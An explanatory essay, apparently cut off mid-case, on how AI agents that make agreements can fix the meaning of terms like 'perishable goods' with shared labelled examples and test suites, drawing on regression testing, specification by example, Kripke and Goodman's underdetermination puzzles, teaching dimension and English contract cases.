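# Fixing the meaning of terms in agreements between AI agents with shared examples and test suites

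## Agreed terms, labelled examples and test suites

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks such as ordering stock or booking lorries with little human direction. Companies can let these agents make agreements with one another, and money depends on what some of the words in those agreements mean. One way to fix the meanings is for both sides to hold the same set of example cases, each with an agreed answer, and to require each agent to reproduce the answers. Programmers have long used agreed examples to settle with customers what software should do, and lawyers similarly put worked examples into contracts.

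In an invented example, a grocer runs a purchasing agent and a carrier runs a dispatch agent. The agents agree that the carrier will pay the grocer €200 for every full hour that a delivery of "perishable goods" is late, and nothing for other late goods. "Perishable goods" is an *agreed term*, a word or phrase in an agreement whose application affects a duty, a right or a payment. The term's *extension* is the set of cases it applies to, here every perishable consignment the carrier will ever handle. Nobody can list them all, since most do not exist yet.

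A *definition in words* tries to give a rule for what a term covers. The parties might write that goods are perishable if they "spoil within ten days of dispatch when stored as the label directs". This rule is short and general, and it clearly covers strawberries, but much of the difficulty remains in the word "spoil", which could mean that a lettuce has wilted or that it has rotted. The University of Oxford's *Illustrating using Examples*, a guide for software teams, warns that requirements in natural language are ambiguous and rarely complete. It says the problem is worst when a phrase seems obvious but takes knowledge of the trade to understand fully.

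A *labelled example* is a recorded case with the parties' joint verdict on whether a term applies. For example, they might agree that lettuce that will wilt in six days and rot in fourteen is "perishable". To turn this into a *test case*, the parties need an input (the description of the lettuce), an expected result ("perishable") and a rule for deciding whether an actual result matches. The standard definitions in *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from the testing company imbus, list the inputs, expected results and any preconditions. A *test suite* is the full set of test cases that an agent must pass to count as using the agreed terms correctly.

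The matching rule needs more thought for an AI agent than for a calculator. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls this rule a grader, which may be a few lines of code, another model with a scoring guide, or a person. Code costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but it fails a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form. If the dispatch agent must answer only "perishable" or "not perishable", comparing the two strings is enough. What an agent does can also differ from what it reports. When a flight-booking agent announces a booking, in Anthropic's example, the grader should check whether the reservation exists. The equivalent for the carrier is to check the penalty that reaches the grocer's account.

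### What an update can break

Some months later the carrier *retrains* its model, adjusting the model's internal numbers using new data, so the same input may now produce a different output. The agreement hasn't changed. But suppose the old model represented goods by how long they keep, and the new one, trained largely on records from refrigerated lorries, represents them by the temperature at which they must travel. The carrier's *ontology*, the categories and features an agent uses to describe the world, has then changed.

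The retrained agent classifies most goods as it did before, including strawberries, which spoil quickly and travel cold, and tinned tomatoes, which do neither. Fresh bread spoils within days but travels at room temperature, so the agent now groups it with the tomatoes and no longer pays when bread arrives late. This is a *regression*, a behaviour that was right before an update and is wrong after it.

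Regression testing, at its simplest, means running the old tests again after a change. imbus' *regression testing* entry reproduces an international standard's definition, which covers changes to the software and to the environment it runs in. A note to the definition adds that whether a set of tests is sufficient depends on the item being tested and on the modification. For the carrier, a suite large enough to check a repair to its billing code may be far too small to check a new model, which could change any verdict.

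There is a further complication, which is that a language model's output partly depends on chance. As *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, a test can pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has touched the system. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression testing of agents, therefore replaces the usual test condition, f(x) = y, with a condition on probability:

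P[f(x) satisfies φ] ≥ θ

Here f is the agent, x is the input (for example, a consignment of bread), φ is the condition on the output ("the verdict is perishable") and θ is the pass rate the parties require, such as 95 per cent. A regression has occurred when p_new < p_base − δ, where p_base is the pass rate before the update, p_new is the pass rate after it and δ is the smallest drop that matters. If there are too few runs to decide, the test result is "inconclusive".

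Testing this carefully requires many runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 10 per cent risk of a miss. For 50 scenarios that comes to 5,000 runs, or $25,000 to $75,000 if each run is a complex task costing $5 to $15. Asking only for a verdict on a pallet of bread should cost far less, but the grocer and the carrier still have to agree how many runs to count and how many may fail. Anthropic calculates that an agent that is right 75 per cent of the time will pass three runs in a row only about 42 per cent of the time.

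### Specification by example

The practice of specifying software with shared examples and tests is older than language models. The programmer Ward Cunningham wrote FIT, a tool that let non-programmers supply tests as tables. In an essay reposted with Chinese annotations as *TDD的核心*, the software writer Martin Fowler recalls being struck by the phrase "specification by example" at a workshop in 2002. The consultant Gojko Adzic later gave the fullest account of the practice in *Specification by Example* (2011), which draws on case studies of about 50 projects.

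The people who want the software and the people who build it work through concrete cases together, using real values. They keep the illustrative cases, write them in a form that a tool can run, and run them whenever the software changes. Adzic explains in the chapter *Illustrating using examples* that analysts, developers and testers otherwise each invent their own examples, and nothing ensures that these are consistent. The shared collection becomes what Adzic calls *living documentation*, an account of what the system does that is as reliable as the program code and much easier to read. It stays reliable because the tool keeps running it against the system, so an outdated entry shows up as a failed test.

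A FIT table, as FitNesse's *The Fit Acceptance Testing Framework* explains, begins with a row naming the piece of code that will interpret the rest. In the most common style, each later row holds inputs and expected outputs. The tool feeds in the inputs and compares what comes back. Leaving out that first technical row, a table for the grocer and the carrier might look like this:

| Goods | Hours late | Perishable? | Penalty |
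|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh strawberries | 3 | yes | €600 |
| Fresh strawberries | 0 | yes | €0 |
| Tinned tomatoes | 3 | no | €0 |
| Fresh bread | 2 | yes | €400 |
| Frozen peas, freezer working | 5 | no | €0 |

The third column is needed because the carrier pays no penalty for either on-time strawberries or late tomatoes, so a test that checked only the penalty would not show whether the agent had classified the on-time strawberries correctly.

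Many teams now write their examples as sentences instead. One might read "*given* a pallet of fresh bread, *when* it arrives two hours late, *then* the carrier owes €400." Martin Fowler's *Given When Then* (2013) credits this format to Daniel Terhorst-North and Chris Matts. Gherkin, the keyword language of the testing tool Cucumber, lets a team combine sentences with tables. According to Cucumber's *Gherkin Reference*, the tool treats the sentence as a template and runs it once for each row of a table of values.

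Adzic's chapter *Living documentation* distinguishes two popular ways of looking at the process. The *acceptance-testing* model centres on the automated tests, which mainly give developers a clear target and protect against regressions. The *system-behaviour-specification* model centres on the conversation in which people write the scenarios, and its main benefit is a shared understanding. Adzic considers neither superior, but recommends the acceptance-testing view to teams starting out with many quality problems. A grocer who wants to know whether the carrier's new model passes or fails is taking the acceptance-testing view. If the two companies still disagree about frozen peas, they need to talk through the scenarios first.

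Adzic's opening chapter, *Key benefits*, describes Sierra, a project at the bank BNP Paribas that pooled data on bonds from many systems. Those systems and the organisations behind them used the same terms with different meanings. Two attempts to build Sierra failed. The third succeeded, partly because working from examples gave the team a shared understanding, and Sierra ran from 2005 with no major incidents in production. Another team, at Pyxis Technologies in Montreal, was in a position close to the carrier's. After a year it had to rewrite the core of a workplace chatbot from scratch, and it relied on its collection of examples for confidence that the new engine would behave like the old one.

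These are success stories, told mostly by the people who achieved them, and Adzic concedes that the effect of any single idea on a project is hard to isolate. Yagel (2011), in *Can Executable Specifications Close the Gap between Software Requirements and Implementation?*, found that such methods were hardly used, and suspected that their advocates had paid too much attention to tools and too little to people who do not program.

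### Teaching, settling and checking

A shared example can serve three purposes, and it helps to distinguish them because an example that suits one may be poor for another.

An example can teach a meaning to someone who does not have it. Training material from Industrial Logic, a software consultancy, describes a hypothetical business that treats every month as thirty days in its accounts. The business expert writes three cases on a whiteboard: 1 April to 1 May is 30 days, 1 February to 1 March is 30 "even though 28", and 1 January to 1 February is 30 although really 31. From these, a newcomer gets the idea and knows what to ask next. Good teaching uses only a few examples, chosen where a misunderstanding is likely. In *The Art of Agile Development*, James Shore remarks that programmers do not need to see how to delete an invoice but may well need examples of when deleting one is allowed.

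An example can also settle a meaning that was undecided. In *Examples make it easy to spot inconsistencies* (2009), Adzic describes a workshop at which seven teams worked from a gambling site's rules for blackjack. One rule gave the house the win whenever the dealer had a blackjack, and another returned the player's money if both sides had the same cards, so the rules conflicted when both had a blackjack. Each team's designated expert ruled on such cases and wrote the ruling down as an example. One team used examples to define the words "bust" and "blackjack" before going on to the payouts, while the others left those terms implicit in the results.

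Afterwards everyone separately wrote down the outcome of three hard cases that the rules did not properly explain. In six of the seven teams, the members' answers matched. This was a show of hands at Adzic's own workshop, with no comparison group, so it is weak evidence about how well the method works in general. It does illustrate that settling a term means making a decision. Adzic expected different teams to reach different answers because their experts had made different decisions, and no team would have been wrong. Similarly, the carrier might reasonably have called the frozen peas perishable, and they count as non-perishable because the parties decided so.

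The remaining job is to check that an agreed meaning is still in force. Phil Cowans, whose team at the concert website Songkick rebuilt part of the site, told Adzic that they could make large changes quickly because a test would catch any change in what the site did. Checking works better with more tests. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had more than 30,000 checks on its engineering software by early 2010, too many for a newcomer to learn a term by reading them. Shore, in *Five Ways to Misuse Fit*, even warns that teams who automate their regression tests with FIT will regret it, since its strength is that customers are comfortable putting examples in tables. The jobs can also conflict more directly. If the carrier trains its new model on the same examples that the grocer later uses as tests, a pass may show only that the model has memorised them.

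### Why compare answers and not models

The two companies would probably rather use examples than inspect how each model represents "perishable". The carrier is unlikely to let a customer examine the inner workings of its model. Two models built by different developers may not have any internal part that corresponds to the term, and if they do, those parts may not match. Retraining can also change a model's internals without changing any of its verdicts, so the grocer could not tell from an internal difference whether any payment is about to change.

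Testers have a similar rule for ordinary software. The *Gherkin Reference* advises checking only what a user or an outside system can observe, not the contents of the database. It also suggests writing examples as though the year were 1922 and there were no computers. "Fresh bread, two hours late, €400" follows this advice. A grocer or a judge can understand it, and it will mean the same thing after both companies have replaced their models several times.

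The grocer gives up any view of how the answers came about. Fowler reports a related objection, that a supplier could satisfy a specification made of tests by returning stored answers to exactly those inputs. He gives what he calls a flippant reply, that anyone worried about this has bigger problems than the choice of method. More seriously, he grants that tests are always incomplete and need other mechanisms behind them, and says that the practice works only where "both sides are collaborating and not fighting". That is a fair assumption for a development team and its customer. The grocer and the carrier may also be on good terms, but each late hour on which they disagree about the bread moves €200 from one to the other.

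## What a finite set of examples can settle

The dispatch agent may pass every test on the shared list and still misclassify next week's deliveries. The more meanings of "perishable goods" that fit the recorded verdicts, the less the grocer can infer from a pass. A great many meanings fit unless something else rules them out. The argument for this has three premises.

1. At any given moment the parties have recorded finitely many labelled examples.
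2. The term must also apply to cases outside the record, and there is no fixed limit on how many will turn up.
3. For any finite record, at least two readings agree on every recorded case and disagree about some other case.

So the record alone does not fix what the term means. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*.

The third premise is easy to prove. We can take any reading that fits the record and reverse its verdict on a single case outside the record. This gives a *rival reading*, a different meaning of the term that still fits every recorded example. Even an arbitrary reading can count as a meaning if we accept the philosopher David Lewis's argument that for any set of things, however miscellaneous, there is a property that exactly those things have, namely membership of the set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains. On this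 permissive way of counting, if n kinds of goods have no verdict yet, 2^n readings fit the record. For twenty kinds, that is 1,048,576 readings. Each new example halves the number, but new kinds of goods keep arriving.

Nobody would sign a contract with most of these readings in mind. It is harder than it looks, though, to say what disqualifies them.

### Quus and grue

Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a function called *quus*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

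x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke's function "quus" gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If a speaker has only ever added numbers below 57, everything she has said so far fits both functions. A suite with every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 would contain 3,249 test cases, and an agent that computed quus would pass them all.

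The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, without doubting her memory or her arithmetic. Kripke has him reject at least ten candidates. One is that she learned a general instruction to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives a different result for large heaps. He can give the same reply to any further instruction. Companies that back up their examples with a definition have a mild form of the same problem. If they define "perishable" as "spoils", they still need to know whether a wilted lettuce has spoiled.

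Nelson Goodman had raised a related puzzle in 1954. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, a thing counts as *grue* in two cases: if someone observes it before a chosen time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Until t, every emerald examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first emerald examined after t will be green if the first generalisation is true and blue if the second is.

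The grocer and the carrier face both Kripke's question of what a speaker meant and Goodman's question of what to predict. Goodman's arises whenever a model that learned "perishable" from labelled examples has to classify an unfamiliar product, and Kripke's arises when the companies argue about what they agreed last year.

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since "green" can also be defined with one. Let *bleen* apply to things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise". Which reading looks contrived therefore depends on the vocabulary one starts from, which is a problem for two companies whose models may describe goods in different terms.

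Goodman's own solution was that people should prefer *entrenched* predicates like "green", which they have often used in past predictions. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, Kahane argued that this fails too. Even if it works for people, it may not work for a newly retrained model, which has made no predictions of its own, although it has learned from text by people who have made many.

### What might exclude the odd readings

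The argument is only about what the record fixes *alone*, so the natural response is to add something to the record.

One view is that a speaker's dispositions fix what she means. She means addition by "plus" if she would give the sum whenever anyone asked for it, including for numbers she has never added before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three difficulties. One is that her dispositions are finite, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for numbers too large for her to handle. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody can get it there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without changing its nature, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers.

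Another difficulty is accounting for error. Suppose someone always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix her meaning, she has made no mistake and means something else by "plus". Kripke's main complaint is that dispositions describe what a speaker *will* say, while meaning concerns what she *should* say.

AI agents are unusual because a company can store an exact copy of a model and test its dispositions years later. The grocer and the carrier could agree that "perishable goods" are whatever a stored version of the carrier's model classifies as perishable, with its settings fixed so that the same input always gives the same output. The limit on size hardly matters here, since no delivery is too large to describe, but error matters a good deal. If the stored model wrongly classifies goat's cheese as non-perishable, then goat's cheese is non-perishable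 under the agreement, and the grocer has accepted all of the model's other mistakes without seeing them. Without such a clause, the carrier has an old model and a new one with different dispositions, and nothing in that difference shows which one it ought to follow.

Lewis proposed adding something about the world instead. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, in the sense that things which share them really are alike. By this standard, only adding counts as going on in the same way when the numbers get large. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", since it does one thing or another depending on the size of the numbers. When a speaker's words and behaviour fit both, the correct interpretation is the more natural one, so addition is the default. Lewis allowed that a person can intend to quadd, but only by going out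 of her way, for example by saying so to herself. People read contracts similarly, and recognise a strange exception only if it is written down.

Philosophers have objected that a notion of naturalness suited to physical properties may not extend to mathematical functions, and that people know what they mean without first working out which properties are natural. Two AI agents face more practical problems. Lewis noted that simplicity depends on vocabulary, because any theory, however complicated, can be reduced to a single short axiom by coining a predicate for it. His remedy was to let the basic vocabulary name only perfectly natural properties. But a trained model has whatever features its training produced, and nobody knows how to check whether those features match the perfectly natural properties.

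Naturalness also rules out readings that nobody would propose, such as "perishable until next Tuesday", but leaves the ones that parties might dispute. "Spoils quickly" and "needs refrigeration" are both natural properties, and a grocer and a carrier might end up in court over which one "perishable" means.

The remaining reply, which Kripke found in Wittgenstein, appeals to a community. Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up looking for a fact about the individual that fixes what she means. Instead, people may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and her mistakes are not bizarre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this helps a customer who wants five apples distinguish grocers who will go on as he does from those with quus-like inclinations.

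Critics answer that if no facts determine whether anyone follows a rule, none determine whether someone follows the community's rule either. A community's past usage is also finite, so a sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way. On George Wilson's reading of Kripke, part of this objection is right, and what people mean by an expression gets settled only over time. This view is controversial in philosophy, but it fairly describes commerce, where traders, arbitrators and courts keep deciding cases that nobody foresaw.

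Of these replies, practice is the safest for two AI agents to rely on. It requires no agreement about which properties are natural, and it does not turn one model's errors into terms of the contract. The agents do need a person or body outside themselves to rule on new cases, because two agents make a very small community. If both run on the same underlying model, they may agree about a new product for reasons unrelated to how the trade uses the word. Relying on practice also gives the companies no way to know in advance how a case that nobody has considered will be decided.

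### Excluding a stated list of rivals

Software testers have long faced the same problem. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) begins with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Researchers then looked for a general way to choose tests so that any program that passed them would be correct, but they soon recognised that no computable criterion could guarantee this. A more modest approach is to specify which alternatives the tests should rule out.

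Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, give the exact definitions, drawing on work by Budd and Angluin from 1982. Let P be the program under test, P_c the correct program and T a set of test inputs. T is *reliable* for P with respect to P_c if

[P(x) = P_c(x) for every x in T] → P = P_c

where the last equals sign means that the two programs agree on every input. In other words, if P is wrong anywhere, some test in T exposes it. This is just what the grocer wants, but the definition gives her no way of checking that she has it. To know that T would catch the carrier's error, she would have to know where the error lies.

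The second definition replaces the single correct program with a class of alternatives, 𝒫. T is *adequate* for P with respect to 𝒫 if it is reliable with respect to every program in 𝒫. For an agreement, P can be the reading that the parties intend, and 𝒫 can be the readings that an agent might be using. A test set is then adequate if every rival reading in the class gets at least one test wrong. If an agent's reading belongs to the class and the agent passes every test without luck, it is using the intended reading.

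That conclusion depends on how well the class 𝒫 is chosen. Some testers build 𝒫 by planting small faults in the program, one at a time. Bergadano and Gunetti think no general-purpose class is adequate, because each problem has its own likely mistakes, so they would have the programmer describe the alternatives. In one of their examples, a program for checking whether an item is on a list has some fixed lines and four optional ones, giving 16 possible programs. Two companies could similarly list the features that a reading of "perishable" might plausibly use, such as spoilage, temperature and the date on the packet.

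The companies are in a position similar to that of someone testing a program without a precise specification. Bergadano and Gunetti write that the correct program in that case is "the one the tester has in mind", a definition they call not very informative. A list of rivals is more useful because both sides can read it, argue about it and add to it.

Elaine Weyuker connected testing with learning in 1983. In her proposal, as Bergadano and Gunetti explain it, a tester gives the test inputs and the program's outputs to a procedure that infers programs from examples. The test set is *inference adequate* if the inferred program is equivalent to both the original program and its specification. The grocer could similarly show the labelled examples to a model that has never seen the contract and check whether it classifies other goods as intended. Success would be encouraging, but another learner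 might infer something else from the same examples. Bergadano and Gunetti point out that most approaches to induction restrict the possible answers in advance. In a neural network, the restriction comes from the network's structure.

Their version therefore names the class explicitly. A test set is adequate exactly when a learner restricted to that class could work out the right program from the examples and *know* that it needed no more. Knowing this is harder than finding the right program. Suppose "perishable" means "spoils within ten days, with some finite number of exceptions". A learner could keep guessing "ten days, with the exceptions seen so far". If every kind of goods eventually turns up, its guess will at some point become right and stay right, but the learner will never know that it has seen the last exception. No finite test set is adequate for this class, because there may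 always be another exception outside the set. Trade terms tend to pick up exceptions in this way.

### Three readings of "perishable goods"

A small class shows how the definitions work. Suppose the grocer signs a separate agreement with a warehouse, which charges €30 extra per pallet for handling "perishable goods". The companies have no examples yet. Between them they can think of three readings:

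- A: physically spoils within 14 days at room temperature
- B: needs refrigeration
- C: shelf life under 30 days

They intend A. (The grocer's agreement with the carrier must use a different reading, because it classifies frozen peas as not perishable even though they spoil within days at room temperature.) The table shows how each reading classifies five items. Shelf life means how long an item lasts when stored as its label directs, and refrigeration includes freezing. Unopened insulin typically lasts about four weeks at room temperature and much longer in a refrigerator.

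| Item | A | B | C | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | yes | yes | yes | perishable |
| Tinned beans | no | no | no | not perishable |
| Ice cream | yes | yes | no | perishable |
| Bread | yes | no | yes | perishable |
| Insulin | no | yes | no | not perishable |

The examples most people would think of first, strawberries and tinned beans, don't rule out any of the three readings, because all three count strawberries as perishable and tinned beans as not perishable. Adding a hundred similar items would make the suite look thorough without narrowing the term's meaning.

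Ice cream is a better example. Labelling it "perishable" excludes C, because ice cream keeps for months in a freezer. Giving bread the same label excludes B, because bread doesn't need to be refrigerated. Together they leave only A, so these two examples are adequate for the class {A, B, C}. Insulin excludes B a second time, which may protect against a mistaken label but doesn't change which readings remain.

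### How many examples a meaning needs

The size of the smallest example set that singles out a concept within a class is its *teaching dimension*. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a whole class as the figure for its hardest concept:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over T in T(c) of |T|)

Here C is the class, c is a concept in it, T(c) is the collection of example sets that only c fits, and |T| is the number of examples in the set T. The examples must work for *any* learner that chooses a concept consistent with them, which excludes private codes. Otherwise, two agents might agree that listing strawberries first means reading A, which would be efficient, but a judge who didn't know the code couldn't tell which reading they meant.

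With the five items above, A has a teaching dimension of two, because no single item separates it from both B and C. B needs only one example, insulin labelled "perishable", which fits only B. C also needs only one, ice cream labelled "not perishable". The class therefore has a teaching dimension of two. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) gives a larger example with thirteen concepts over five items. One concept needs a single example. The concept that applies to none of the items needs all five, because for each item, another concept applies to that item alone.

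A large class does not always need many examples. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, describe a learner that must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about ten if it can choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two, one just below the threshold and one just above. If the grocer and the warehouse agreed that "perishable" means "spoils within N days at room temperature" and only N were in doubt, they could settle it with a product that spoils on day 14, labelled perishable, and another that spoils on day 15, labelled not perishable. Counting in whole days, those two examples would rule out every value of N except 14, even though infinitely many were possible beforehand.

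This works because the teacher knows which answers the learner is considering. Zhu, Singla and colleagues also show that a teacher can fail by misjudging the learner's method. One exact point is enough to teach the slope of a line through the origin to a learner that uses ordinary least squares. A learner that uses ridge regression, which pulls its estimate towards zero, will get the wrong slope from that point, but the teacher can compensate by moving the point off the line. Parties to an agreement can't do the same, because adjusting a label to suit the warehouse's model would also give the grocer's model a false example.

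### A reading that retraining adds

Now suppose that the warehouse retrains its model on several years of clearance sales. The old model described goods by how they spoil, how cold they must be and what date is on the packet. The new one also represents how quickly they lose their price. This makes a new reading available:

- D: loses its market value within 14 days

If the goods sit at room temperature, as in A, and insulin sells at full price while it is still usable, D matches the agreed verdict on every item in the suite.

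| Item | A | D | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | yes | yes | perishable |
| Tinned beans | no | no | not perishable |
| Ice cream | yes | yes | perishable |
| Bread | yes | yes | perishable |
| Insulin | no | no | not perishable |
| Newspapers | no | yes | none recorded |

After two weeks, a newspaper is physically sound but worth almost nothing. If the new model uses D, it will pass all five tests and then charge the grocer €30 extra for every pallet of newspapers. The companies were right to call the tests adequate for {A, B, C}, but the same tests and labels are not adequate for {A, B, C, D}. Running the tests more often or demanding a higher pass rate would not help, because A and D give the same answers on all five.

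A test suite is adequate only for a particular class of readings, and changing the ontology can add readings to that class even if the tests stay the same. Labelling newspapers "not perishable" would exclude reading D, but someone must first think of D or of newspapers.

One extra reading can increase the number of examples needed by much more than this. Suppose the warehouse insures a catalogue of 1,000 products, and both companies know that the policy excludes exactly one. A single example, the excluded product labelled "not covered", identifies it. Now suppose the policy might also cover everything, and that this is what the companies mean. Each product labelled "covered" eliminates only the reading that excludes that product, so they need all 1,000 examples. Goldman and Kearns use a class with this structure to show that the teaching dimension can reach its maximum, the number of concepts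 minus one. They also prove that whenever a class reaches this maximum, removing one particular concept reduces the teaching dimension to one.

Retraining can also remove a reading from those a model can represent. If the new model could no longer represent physical spoilage, it could not be using A, and a perfect score would show only that some other reading fits the five examples. The companies cannot easily check for this. They can list the rival readings that worry them, but not all the readings a large neural network could have learned, and models with equal test scores can behave differently on other inputs. Bergadano and Gunetti note that no procedure can always decide whether two programs are equivalent, so their own test generator, which adds cases until no listed rival survives, relies on a time-limited search. The warehouse can truthfully report that its new model passed every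 test, but the grocer still needs to know what other readings of "perishable" the model could now be using, and an unchanged suite does not show this.

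## Whether examples define a term or only illustrate it

Companies rarely rely on examples alone. The grocer and the carrier have a schedule of labelled examples, but their agreement also provides that goods are perishable if they "spoil within ten days of dispatch when stored as the label directs". The examples and the written rule can classify the same delivery differently, although having both seems safer than having only one.

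Suppose the schedule includes a yoghurt that keeps for 21 days in a refrigerator. The companies labelled it "perishable" because they wanted to cover chilled dairy products, but nobody checked the label against the definition. If a pallet of this yoghurt arrives three hours late, the carrier owes nothing under the ten-day rule but €600 under the example.

The standing of the examples determines which answer prevails. *Overriding* examples bind the parties even where they contradict the wording. *Subordinate* examples bind the parties only where the wording allows more than one reading. *Illustrative* examples help a reader understand the wording but are not binding. The table applies each standing to the yoghurt and to the lettuce from earlier, which wilts in six days, rots in fourteen and is labelled "perishable".

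| Standing of the examples | Yoghurt, 3 hours late | Lettuce, 3 hours late |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding | €600 | €600 |
| Subordinate | €0 | €600 |
| Illustrative | €0 | €600 only if wilting counts as spoiling |

The definition leaves open whether a wilted lettuce has spoiled, so the lettuce example doesn't contradict it and can settle the point even if examples are subordinate to definitions. If the example is only illustrative, the carrier can still argue that "spoil" means rot and that whoever compiled the schedule chose a bad example. The UK's Consumer Credit Act 1974 has a schedule of subordinate examples to illustrate its terminology, and section 188 makes the rest of the Act prevail if the two conflict.

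Whether the examples override the definition also determines what counts as a regression. Suppose the carrier's old model learned from the schedule and paid for late yoghurt, while its new model reasons from the definition and doesn't. The update is a regression if the examples override the definition. If the definition prevails, the update corrected an old mistake, and the companies should change the test that the new model now fails. Until they do, an agent that must pass every test to stay in service will treat the yoghurt as perishable, so in practice the examples override the definition whatever the contract provides.

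### Three English disputes

When a contract doesn't say whether its examples define a term or only illustrate it, a court has to decide. English judges ask what a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have understood the language to mean. According to the law firm Fenwick Elliott (2026), they read the contract as a whole and check each suggested interpretation against the other provisions and the consequences it would have. They disregard earlier negotiations and what either side privately intended. The carrier would therefore gain little by showing that its model had always represented "perishable" in an unusual way.

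The judge in *Starbev v Interbrew* (2014) made influential remarks about examples, though the case was mostly about other things. The brewer Interbrew had sold its business in Central and Eastern Europe to Starbev, a company backed by the private-equity firm CVC. Interbrew thought the price was $200 million too low, so the agreement gave it a share of CVC's profit from a resale above certain multiples of the "Investment Amount". After Starbev resold the business in 2012, the two sides disagreed about whether that amount included €20.4 million of transaction costs. Including them would raise the threshold and favour Starbev.

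Mr Justice Blair included the costs. The In-House Lawyer, a legal magazine, reports that he gave weight to the fact that Interbrew knew about them, since its own estimate before the deal had allowed for fees. Interbrew won the argument over a €500 million note that was part of the resale price. Blair found that the note's dominant purpose was to reduce the payments to Interbrew, which an anti-avoidance clause forbade. In 2016 the Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal on the meaning of "purpose".

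The law firm Haynes Boone's *Inconsistent Contract Terms* (2020) explains that the sale agreement also contained an illustration that did not fully match the text. Blair saw no reason to interpret illustrations differently from other terms. He suggested that they might deserve particular attention in a long financial contract full of standard wording, because the parties had thought about them, but he did not rank them above the text. *High Court Ruling in the Altera v. Premier Oil Case* (Gamble and Freeman, 2020) quotes his qualification that the answer "depends on the terms of the illustration read in context".

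Examples decided the outcome in *Sutton Housing Partnership Ltd v Rydon Maintenance Ltd* (2017). Sutton managed a London borough's housing and hired Rydon to repair it. The contract let Sutton terminate if Rydon fell below a "Minimum Acceptable Performance" on any of several measures and failed to improve. Rydon's bonus depended on where its results fell between the minimum and a target. The drafters never listed the minimums as terms and gave them only in three tables headed "example", which worked through the bonus for imaginary results.

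In November 2014 Sutton gave notice that Rydon was below several minimums. For example, Rydon had completed 74.5 per cent of repairs correctly at the first attempt, and Sutton took the minimum to be 94 per cent. Sutton terminated the contract in December. Rydon argued that the contract had no minimums, and both an adjudicator and a deputy High Court judge agreed. If the examples were binding, the judge would have expected the contract to say so, though he thought the issues were finely balanced.

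The Court of Appeal reversed this decision. Without minimums, Sutton could not use its main power to terminate for poor service, and nobody could calculate Rydon's bonus. Both companies must therefore have meant to set minimums, and only the tables contained any. Lord Justice Jackson concluded that only the performance figures in the tables were hypothetical. The other columns stated terms of the contract or were calculated from those terms.

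The same distinction applies to the grocer and the carrier's test table. The row "Fresh bread, 2 hours late, perishable, €400" describes an imaginary delivery, but its verdict and penalty are meant to be binding. The companies can avoid Sutton's trouble by marking which columns are binding and which only describe the imaginary delivery.

Sutton's tables covered only the contract's first year, and the alleged failures came in the second. Every minimum in the tables was three percentage points below its target, so Jackson subtracted three points from the second-year targets. The examples were also consistent with the first-year minimums staying in force. On that reading, the minimum for residents' satisfaction with communal repairs would have been 91 per cent instead of 93. Rydon scored 61.5 per cent in the quarter in question, so it missed the minimum on either reading.

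### The extra step in *Altera v Premier Oil*

In *Altera Voyageur v Premier Oil* (2020), the examples and the wording produced different sums. Premier, an oil company, hired a floating production vessel from Altera at a daily rate that depended on how much of the time the vessel's systems were available. The target was 95 per cent. RPC's *Contractual interpretation* (2020), a law firm's account of the case, gives the written formula for each system:

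(100% + (A − 95%) × k) × w

Here A is the system's actual availability, w is its weight, and k is 2 when availability is above the target and 1 when it is below. An appendix gave two worked examples, both with two steps that the formula lacked. Everyone agreed that step 5, which added up the results for the different systems, belonged there. The parties disagreed about step 6, which divided by the target availability.

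A simplified vessel with one system, where w is 1, shows why dividing the total by 95 per cent in step 6 mattered. At 93 per cent availability, the written formula gives 98 per cent of the normal hire. Dividing by 95 per cent raises this to about 103.2 per cent, so Altera earns more than the normal hire despite missing the target. With the division, the hire rises above normal once availability passes 90 per cent, instead of 95 per cent.

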